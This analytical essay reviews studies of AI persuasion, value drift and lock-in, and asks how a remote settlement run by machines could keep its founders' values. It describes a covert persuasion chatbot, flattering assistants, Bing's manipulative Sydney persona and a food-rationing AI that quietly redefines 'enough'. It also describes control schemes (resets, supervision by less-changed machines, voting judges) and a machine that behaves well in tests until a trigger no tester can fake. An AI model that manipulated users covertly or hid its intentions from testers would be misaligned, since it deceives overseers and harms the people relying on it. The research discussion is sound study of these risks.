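*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

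| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have said in their place. They matched it only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied.

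In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

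People may not become more guarded when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued with people about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine.

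Covert persuasion in everyday use had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

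Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no sign that the effects measured in studies have appeared outside them, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. A settlement's machines might be better able to persuade people than a chatbot is, because if they ran the schools, children would have to sit through their lessons.

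### From eight weeks to a lifetime

The eight-week experiment is good evidence that occasional hints don't quickly change adults who already have an opinion. The hints' effect over a lifetime depends on how they add up. Suppose they push a resident's opinion by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, always in the same direction.

If the pushes never fade, they total 2.2 standard deviations in ten years, about thirty times as much as adults in the long-running panel surveys moved in a decade. If they fade steadily, at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for open persuasion, about a seventh of each push is left after ten months, and the total levels off at about 0.11 standard deviations. If that last seventh never fades, the lasting parts add up to 0.3 standard deviations in ten years and nearly 2 in sixty. All three assumptions fit the same result after eight weeks, so the experiment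 doesn't show which is right.

The people in the experiment also already had a view before the chatbot argued against it. A child who asks a machine tutor why everyone gets the same rations may have no view yet, so the tutor's answer becomes the starting point. Participants could also talk to friends and read news that the altered chatbot had no part in, while a settlement resident's friends would have had the same tutor.

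Warnings help people on Earth resist persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation gave people some protection, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to. But in a settlement, machines whose values had drifted would pass on the new values in ordinary lessons and advice. Nobody would have instructed them to persuade anyone, so there would be no hidden purpose to disclose.

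Corrections help too, if someone is there to make them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and people it had argued towards the theory came away trusting AI more than those it had argued out of it. Later corrections undid the damage. The researchers knew which claims were false, but someone correcting a settlement's machines would need a source of knowledge, or of values, other than the machines.

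### Assistants that hold people back

Influence can also keep people's values from changing. The Google DeepMind model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* gives every person an assistant that learns and influences their values. The model tracks the person's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would best suit current conditions.

At each step, the assistant's picture of a person's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, a fraction *w* towards the values that suit conditions, and another fraction towards the average of their neighbours' values, plus a small random change. By default, α and λ are 0.1 and *w* is 0.05. People use their assistants more when the assistant's picture is accurate.

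If the best-suited values change at a steady speed, people's values end up trailing them by as much as they change in (1 + α/λ)/*w* steps. The table is calculated from the model's equations, with every parameter except α at its default.

| Assistant's influence (α) | How far people trail changing conditions | Time to make up half of a sudden change | Gap between person and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
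| 0 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 steps | 10 steps |

The last column shows why people in the model don't escape. They decide how far to trust an assistant by how closely it matches them, and the gap between person and assistant stays the same however far behind both fall. The paper calls this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse because a flattering assistant seems to match its user better than it does.

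The paper calls the result value lock-in, and finds it when assistants have a strong influence, update their picture of the user slowly, and outweigh what people learn from experience. In the simulations, recovery from a sudden change became much slower once α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. "Lock-in" is a strong word for this, because in the model, people always catch up once conditions stop changing, as long as they learn something from experience. The model also doesn't specify how long a step is, so eighty steps could be under seven years if each is a month, or more than three human generations if each is a year.

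These assistants would slow the drift of a settlement's values but not stop it, because each assistant's picture of a person changes as the person does. If random change is the only other thing acting on people, the equations imply that assistants reduce the long-run spread of people's values to λ/(α + λ) of what it would otherwise be, or half at the default settings. An assistant that never updated its picture would instead hold a person's values near a fixed point.

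The model assumes that the values suited to current conditions are the right ones, so it counts every delay as a loss. The paper acknowledges that holding people to their old values might protect them from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights. During a long food shortage, for example, ranking people by usefulness might suit conditions well, but the founders would welcome anything that delayed it.

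Nobody in the model is born or dies, so it covers less than a generation. A newborn has no past values for an assistant to learn, so somebody has to decide what values the assistant starts with. In an extended version of the model, the developers' values also influence everyone, making communities more alike even when they have little influence on one another. The developers' values would probably influence a settlement's children most.

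### Opinions that come back as advice

If everyone uses the same AI, it can make them all certain of something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who each estimate an unknown number from measurements with random errors. An AI combines everyone's stated beliefs, giving each a weight *a*, and people then add the AI's answer to their own evidence with a weight *b*. They treat the AI as an independent source, but its answer is partly based on their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice.

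With *n* people, each trip round this loop multiplies the second-hand confidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. If the product is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if *a* and *b* are each a little above 0.1. With 5,000 residents, 0.015 each would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

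They also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents played the people. In one run, the agents began divided over whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. They consulted a supposed expert whose only information was a summary of their opinions. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them held much the same view.

The evidence from real users is less clear. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT fell suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower. In some cases, though, variety increased over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the chatbot.

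Unlike estimates, values may have no correct answer. But residents' own experiences, such as going hungry or watching a neighbour go without, are something like measurements. In a settlement with a strong loop, those experiences would count for less and less against an apparent consensus. Engineers might try to have the AI discount any opinion it had helped to spread, but it would need to know what residents would have thought without it. Nobody could find that out in a settlement that can't exist without machines.

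Less variety also means fewer people who might object. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models skills, but its argument may also apply to moral reasoning. In the model, people in each generation copy the most skilled person they can find, with varying success, and progress depends on the rare learner who does better than the teacher. Using AI improves the typical learner but also makes all learners more alike.

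Zhong and colleagues compare people who let AI do most of the work with people who only take suggestions from it. They assume that handing over the work halves both the average learning error and the spread of results, while taking suggestions cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%. A population that hands over the work does better at first, but one that only takes suggestions overtakes it after 18 generations of learning. Each individual still does better by handing over the work, so in a well-mixed population everyone ends up doing so.

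Taking suggestions can win if the population consists of groups that learn mainly from their own members. Groups that keep their variety then do better in the long run, and other groups copy them or are replaced by them. A lone settlement where everybody learns from everybody else has no such groups. It would have to create them, for instance by giving each habitat its own schools.

### Can people notice that their values have changed?

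Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural change is more dangerous than losing work or political power because it is harder to notice. People can tell when they can't find a job or when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changes a culture, its members may feel only that they now want different things. Protests, boycotts and elections all require people to notice a loss, so Sahoo thinks they would come too late.

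People have often noticed when a stronger culture was replacing their own. In 1901, children in Września, a Polish town Prussia had taken more than a century earlier, refused to take part in religious lessons in German, and their teachers beat them for it. A few years later, tens of thousands of Polish pupils joined similar strikes. The state had controlled their schools for generations, but the pupils spoke Polish at home and heard it in church, so they had something to compare the lessons with.

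Some people also turn against the culture they grew up in. Sarah and Angelina Grimké came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina and became leading campaigners against slavery. They judged slavery by Christian principles that their neighbours also claimed to hold. Sahoo's argument is strongest if all of a person's values change together. If only some change, people can use the unchanged values to criticise the new ones. However, both sisters left South Carolina for Philadelphia and joined the Quakers before they began to campaign.

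People remember these cases because someone resisted. The Gauls mostly adopted Latin after Rome conquered them, and their own language had probably died out by about the sixth century. Their descendants left little sign of missing it. If a settlement's values drifted completely, there might likewise be nobody left who felt the loss.

So Sahoo's claim is too strong for people who still have a home, a church or a book that the dominant culture doesn't control. It is much more plausible for a settlement where machines teach the children, advise the parents and choose which old books to recommend. The founders could leave part of children's upbringing to people, for example by having them teach ethics and history without machine help. That would preserve a second source of values, although each generation of teachers who had grown up with machine tutors would be less independent than the last.

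Sahoo proposes measuring human influence directly instead of asking people whether they feel they have lost any. His index combines the share of popular stories, music and other works made by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people interact with one another compared with how much they interact with AI, and how varied the results are. Residents could calculate it even if they were content. It would show whether they were losing independence, but not whether their values had changed. Sahoo would let citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, set the limits. In a small settlement, the members of the assembly would have grown up with the same machines as everyone else.

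### Fifty machine generations to one human generation

Machines can also change much faster than people can assess the changes. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Sahoo recounts that Sydney's conversations spread within weeks through news articles and social media, which companies use as training data. Researchers later found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

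If a settlement replaces its models twice a year, it gets 50 new ones in a human generation of 25 years. Suppose each differs from the last by a tenth of the smallest change a resident would notice. If the changes go in random directions, the typical total after 25 years is √50 × 0.1, or about 0.7 of that threshold. If they all go in the same direction, the total is five times the threshold, yet a resident who compares each model only with the previous one will still accept all 50.

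People can check for drift much better within a lifetime than across several. Most adults' values seem to change little after about thirty, so an eighty-year-old could judge the newest model by standards she formed a hundred models ago. Her opinion would be most useful if she gave it before hearing the model's own arguments, because AI is so good at persuading people within fifteen minutes. But the machines of her childhood would still have influenced her standards, and once she and her contemporaries had died, nobody alive could make the comparison.

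In this example, three new models would appear in each 18-month cycle of Sahoo's assemblies. He accepts that the assemblies couldn't keep up, and suggests that any new kind of cultural AI should need approval before use. This would slow the adoption of new models to a pace people could follow. A lone settlement could accept the delay more easily than a company on Earth, because no competitor would overtake it. But it couldn't postpone an urgent repair to the software that runs its air supply. The founders would do better to keep that software separate from the models that teach children, so that residents could hold back a new tutor for ten years without delaying such repairs.

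## Could machines keep values steady without people?

A settlement could keep its founders' judgment after the last of them dies by storing a mind at launch and restarting it to rule on later changes. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman combine this idea with four others: error-corrected storage, regular returns to a tested state, supervision by machines that have changed less, and majority votes. They argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are claiming that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would choose it. None of the five mechanisms needs a living person, so if they work, a settlement could keep its founders' values steady with nobody on board.

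### Keeping the record intact

Values can change because the record of them decays. Scribes miscopy words, and stray radiation flips digits in computer memory. Machines can repair these errors almost perfectly by keeping several copies and regularly resetting each digit to the value most copies show. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between repairs, the chance that most copies are wrong at once is about 0.03% with three copies, 0.001% with five and one in two billion with eleven. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with far less duplication.

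Machines can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The number of pieces needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each part of a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as many as each part of a million-step one.

Both methods assume that copies fail independently, but a meteor that hits an archive destroys every copy inside. Finnveden and his co-authors would therefore spread copies over distant sites and replace any that were lost. If a settlement kept archives on several moons, only a disaster that reached all of them, or somebody who set out to destroy them, could erase the founders' values.

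A perfectly preserved charter would still leave many questions open, so the same authors want to store minds. These could be emulated minds, which are human minds run as software copied from a brain, or AI interpreters that had spent a long time before launch discussing difficult cases with the founders and that kept a large archive about them.

### Change without damage

Error correction keeps a machine's data accurate and its programs running as written. Finnveden and his co-authors stress that error correction doesn't prevent a machine's goals from changing as a result of processing data correctly.

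Suppose a settlement's charter promises everyone enough food. The machine that distributes the food learns from accurate records that residents who do little work eat less, so it lowers its estimate of what is enough for them. In a shortage, it gives them smaller rations, in effect ranking residents by usefulness instead of keeping the promise to everyone. None of the machine's data is corrupted, so error correction will preserve the new meaning of "enough" just as it would have preserved the old one.

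If designers could keep an AI's goals in a separate part that learning never changed, error correction would be most of what was needed to keep those goals steady. Finnveden and his colleagues think this may be possible, but they point out that people seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AGI is similar, new experience might sometimes change its values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson also doubts that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. He argues that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

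The lock-in report lists four things that change people's values: ageing, social pressure, bodily conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments. Designers might be able to build machines without the first three, though this is optimistic about social pressure, because groups of today's language models readily conform. New information or arguments are unavoidable, because a machine that never learned anything couldn't run a settlement.

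In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson similarly objects that being immortal isn't enough to keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software is immortal too, and that it "consistently rots". Often the program stays the same but no longer works with the systems around it because they have changed. A settlement's machines might therefore drift in their values if they learn, or become useless if they don't.

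### Returning to a tested state

The most direct way to keep a machine's values steady is to replace it regularly with a saved copy, discarding any changes. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how a government could staff its police and civil service with copies of one saved mind, replacing each with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before its loyalties had time to change.

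If a machine's values take a random step of one unit each month, they will typically be 3.5 units from their starting point after a year and 35 after a century. Resetting them every month will typically keep them within one unit of that point, however long the settlement lasts.

The machine also loses what it has learned. A machine that unblocks pipes could start fresh every morning, but a machine doctor has to remember its patients. It could leave notes for its successor, though the notes might pass on some of the drift, as unfinished work did when AI agents took over a badly run fund. Hanson adds that copies doing different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A settlement could keep a tested state for every trade, but it would then have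 dozens of states to check.

For work that needs long experience, Finnveden and his co-authors propose supervision by machines that have changed less. Engineers would look for the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skills of, say, a reactor designer, and then test the result. While the designer worked, copies of the AI that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. They might not be able to tell a good design from a mediocre one, but they could block a disastrous one. They would also be less exposed to whatever ideas had changed the designer's values. They would probably still let through small departures, and dangerous ones they didn't understand.

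Testers could also stage emergencies and watch how copies of a machine behaved. But a machine with bad intentions might wait for something the testers couldn't fake, such as a message from Earth with a digital signature that any machine can check but only Earth can produce. If it behaved well until such a message came, it would pass every test the settlement could run. The lock-in report suggests supervising machines closely whenever they receive something unprecedented, or reading their internal computations for signs of hidden plans. It says an institution willing to pay for it could probably build AGI that was transparent enough.

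### Five judges and one shared mistake

Majority votes remove most of the drift that affects machines at random. Suppose five stored judges each get one decision in ten wrong, independently of one another, and every case has one right and one wrong answer. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them err, which happens with probabilities of 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, so the panel errs about 0.9% of the time.

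If there is also a 5% chance that something misleads all the judges at once, such as a flaw in their common training or a false report they all read, the panel's error rate becomes 5% + (95% × 0.9%), or about 5.8%.

| Judges | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

Adding judges can never bring the error rate below 5%. Agreement between judges can also mislead a settlement that treats unanimity as proof. Whenever the shared cause is at work, all five judges agree on the wrong answer, so unanimous rulings are wrong about 8% of the time, compared with about 2% for split rulings.

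Adding a weaker judge with different faults helps more than adding ten extra copies of the same judge. Suppose the settlement acts only when a jury of residents agrees with the panel. The jury errs 20% of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the panel's errors, so both are wrong in only 1.2% of cases. However, they disagree in nearly a quarter of cases, which then have to wait. If whatever misleads the judges also misleads the residents, the two bodies approve the wrong answer 5.2% of the time, and the jury adds very little. The result would be similar if residents had learned their values from the machines.

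Finnveden and his co-authors would give the judges different backgrounds and describe each case to them in different ways, so that their errors are less alike. This helps when a report is misleading, but it can't remove a fault the stored mind already had when engineers copied it.

### Which jobs the machines could do

The five mechanisms do different jobs, and some of them can do more than one, depending on how a settlement uses them.

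| Mechanism | Drift it removes | Drift it can miss | Job it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-corrected storage | Damage to stored data | Changes through correct learning | Keeps an anchor's fixed point still |
| Return to a tested state | Changes since the last reset | Flaws in the tested state, and drift passed on in notes | Anchor |
| Reset judges | Drift in whoever makes the ruling | Distorted briefings, and questions nobody asks | Veto, or anchor if they can reverse old decisions |
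| Supervision by less-changed machines | Large, recognisable departures | Small steps, or steps they don't understand | Veto |
| Majority votes | Random differences between machines | Causes that affect every machine | Brake |

Majority votes slow drift but don't stop it. If 25 machines drift independently, their average drifts a fifth as fast as a single machine does.

A reset judge can keep values steady only if it is activated. The lock-in report suggests activating it for high-stakes decisions and whenever machines are uncertain. But the machine that had redefined "enough" wasn't uncertain, so it would have had no reason to consult the judge. The founders could instead have a judge inspect the whole settlement every ten years and give it the power to undo changes that everyone there had accepted.

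None of the mechanisms provides current evidence about living beings. A settlement with no residents might not need that evidence, because nobody there could be kept awake by a humming ventilator. The settlement would need it once the machines began raising children from embryos.

In their lock-in report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about preserving information solid, but are less sure that goals would stay fixed. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. For a trillion years in space, they put the chance that stability is feasible at 20% or more. They first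 posted the report in October 2022, before the experiments that measured drift in language-model agents, so their estimates don't account for those results.

### Waking a founder

An emulated founder seems the most natural replacement for living residents, because she would have human emotions and remember what the charter was for. Nobody has emulated a human mind yet, but Linssen and Koene (2025) think it plausible that somebody eventually will, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. The founders could compare an emulation with the living person before launch, but after she died, the settlement would have no original to check it against.

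Her main advantage over residents is that her standards don't change between hearings, so she can serve as a fixed reference point for the settlement's values. Living residents' values change, so tying the settlement's values to theirs only slows drift.

Emulated people would be less suitable for the settlement's everyday work. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that each copy would care about its own happiness, so copies of one person could conflict. People also change their values in ways that serve no purpose in a machine. Both problems matter less if an emulated person is woken only to give a ruling and is then stopped.

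The volunteers might not be typical founders. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Over a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and slightly fewer that the person would die. People who expect to die each time the settlement switches them off will mostly refuse to serve, so the judges would overrepresent one side of a deep disagreement about what a person is.

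The harder problem is that a judge who wakes after thousands of years has to learn about a changed world before ruling on it. Suppose she needs a year of study for each century she missed, which comes to a hundred years of study after 10,000 years. If a computer ran her mind a thousand times faster than normal, she could finish in about five weeks, but she would still experience a hundred years. If her values moved as fast as those of adults in the long panel surveys, and always in the same direction, they would shift by 0.7 standard deviations before the hearing began. Whoever wrote her lessons could also influence her throughout that century of study.

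A short briefing avoids that risk, but it may lead her to reject changes she would endorse on reflection once she knew the facts behind them. If she is told in one sentence that the charter now protects machines, she might object, even though she would have agreed after seeing the evidence that they suffer. With more study she would block fewer of these changes, but she would also become less like the person the founders stored.

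The settlement could store a new judge every century instead, with each judge approving the next. Nobody would then have much to learn, but small changes could add up from judge to judge, as they do between generations of residents.

Finnveden and his co-authors make a better suggestion, that a settlement could wake many copies of the founder, check whether hearing the evidence in a different order changes their verdict, and let them discuss how to brief further copies. Weaker AI systems would also search for accurate summaries that might make a less-informed judge reject what a better-informed one had approved. This would make it hard to hide a broken promise in a long report.

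When the copies keep disagreeing, according to the same paper, a cautious institution could choose an imperfect option that is clearly not catastrophic and keep its machines away from the argument that caused the trouble. For the suffering machines, that could mean leaving the charter unchanged and never raising the subject again.

Even a perfect copy of a founder couldn't describe the residents' current living conditions from experience and would have no stake in them.

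### If the starting point is wrong

Every reset restores whatever flaws the tested state had. Nobody knows how to make sure that an advanced AI has the goals its makers intended. The lock-in report accepts that this may be very difficult but argues that stable values require only an easier version of the problem. AI at roughly human level would be enough, so nobody would need to align a much more intelligent system. An institution without rivals could also use slow and expensive methods that a company racing its competitors couldn't use.

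They add that the AI's values need only be close enough to its makers'. One imperfect handover to a machine might do less harm than hundreds between human generations. In the random-walk example, unaided human values are typically five units from the founders' after 25 generations, or about 625 years. A machine that started four units away and stayed there would be closer. But every settlement that used the same machine would have the same fault, whereas human settlements would drift in different directions.

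These replies suit a remote settlement fairly well. Its organisers could spend decades testing the machines before launch, and no competitor would be trying to overtake it. But they couldn't recall the ship if they found a fault after launch. If alignment fails, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to be in control, rather than ordinary human politics. In a sealed habitat, the AI would also control the air supply.

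Machines that follow the founders' values perfectly will also preserve their moral mistakes. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares reloading an original AI to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Madison called slavery evil, but he owned slaves all his adult life and didn't free them in his will. If his ghost had held a veto in 1865, it might have blocked the amendment that abolished slavery. A living Madison might eventually have changed his mind, but a copy restarted from the same saved state would be just as reluctant each time it was consulted.

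The lock-in report argues that an institution could be stable against everything except a few kinds of change that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would have let the amendment through if its founders had thought to allow it. The same tools could also be used to block every change. An institution afraid of change could keep even incoherent values stable by forbidding philosophy, and it could prevent new dilemmas by stopping technological progress.

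### The minds that get reset

If machines can have experiences, frequent resets might harm them. A settlement that reset 10,000 machine workers every month would then erase a month of experience 120,000 times a year. According to the lock-in report, such methods would raise severe ethical problems with human minds, and AI systems might also matter morally. The report suggests that designers could perhaps create minds that resets don't harm. It adds that unscrupulous people could use these methods whatever the ethics, so it is worth knowing whether the methods work.

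Shulman suggests that emulated people could consent to deletion. On some views of personal identity, being replaced by a copy from the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson similarly argues that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created.

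A mind consents to being reset before it has done the work. A month later, it may have made friends or want very much to remember what it has seen. The reset erases any such change of heart, so a settlement that asked only freshly loaded minds would hear them agree every time. To find out whether its workers objected, the settlement would have to ask them just before each reset and store their answers where resets couldn't erase them.

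Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* describes a more extreme version, in which emulated people live in a virtual world that resets whenever anything important about it changes. He finds this stability frightening by default, although he can imagine good uses for it, such as protecting human rights. Biological residents would be safe from it, because nobody can restore a living person from a backup.

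### When a correction takes years

A settlement too far away to consult a judge on Earth would have to carry its own copies of that judge. Finnveden and his co-authors think values could stay stable despite the distance, since every expedition could start with the same values and correct its own errors. If two settlements met after a long separation and found that they applied those values differently, they could resolve the difference with a procedure that both had carried from the start.

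A fault found after launch is harder to correct. If engineers on Earth discover that a certain argument reliably misleads the stored judge, the settlement may have made thousands of bad rulings before their warning arrives.

It would also have to decide whether to trust the warning. Earth's values might have drifted, and a changed Earth that wanted to bring the settlement into line would also tell it to replace a faulty judge. The restarted judge could compare the replacement's values with her own, but if her judgment is the problem, she may well reject a sound replacement. Residents who had seen the bad rulings themselves would have some evidence that came from neither Earth nor the judge.

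### Selection instead of stability

Karnofsky thinks that emulated minds could remove most of the forces that have changed societies, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by another, and natural disasters. He considers competition between societies the force most likely to remain, although he is far from confident about any of this. Karnofsky treats competition as an obstacle to stable values, whereas Hanson hopes it will solve the problem he cares about most.

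In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason why minds made in our image should have very different natural rates of drift, after adjusting for the faster pace of their world. They would probably inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who change things. If their economy doubled every three months instead of every twenty years, and their culture sped up by the same factor, they would go through a thousand years of cultural change in twelve and a half years. While settlers at the nearest star waited eight and a half years for advice from Earth, their machines would change as much as a human society does in nearly seven centuries.

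Hanson expects selection to be much stronger among these minds than among people today. Because owners could copy minds faster than the economy grew, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a mind. Cultures that made mistakes could then succumb to poverty and war, as peasant cultures once did. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or fear them so much that they force them to follow human culture.

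This kind of selection would keep cultures able to survive, but it wouldn't preserve their current values. If every mind had to support itself, a promise to feed everyone regardless of usefulness would be among the first commitments to disappear. One reader asked Hanson why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude people altogether. Hanson thinks we should accept digital minds changing their values about as much as our human descendants would have without them. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help founders who want their own values to last.

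Selection also works by letting cultures fail. Hanson wrote in October 2026 that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. To use selection, a lone settlement would have to set up rival communities of machines inside its borders. Residents would have good reason to object, because they would share an air supply with communities that might fail.

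Stability and selection also conflict. Selection needs variety, but error correction removes nearly all copying mistakes, and frequent resets erase much of what machines learn from their different experiences. In Hanson's view, strict control of digital minds would leave the whole civilisation stuck with cultural drift, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work. A settlement might try to let its machines' working methods compete while resetting their values, but that would work only if its engineers could tell the two apart.
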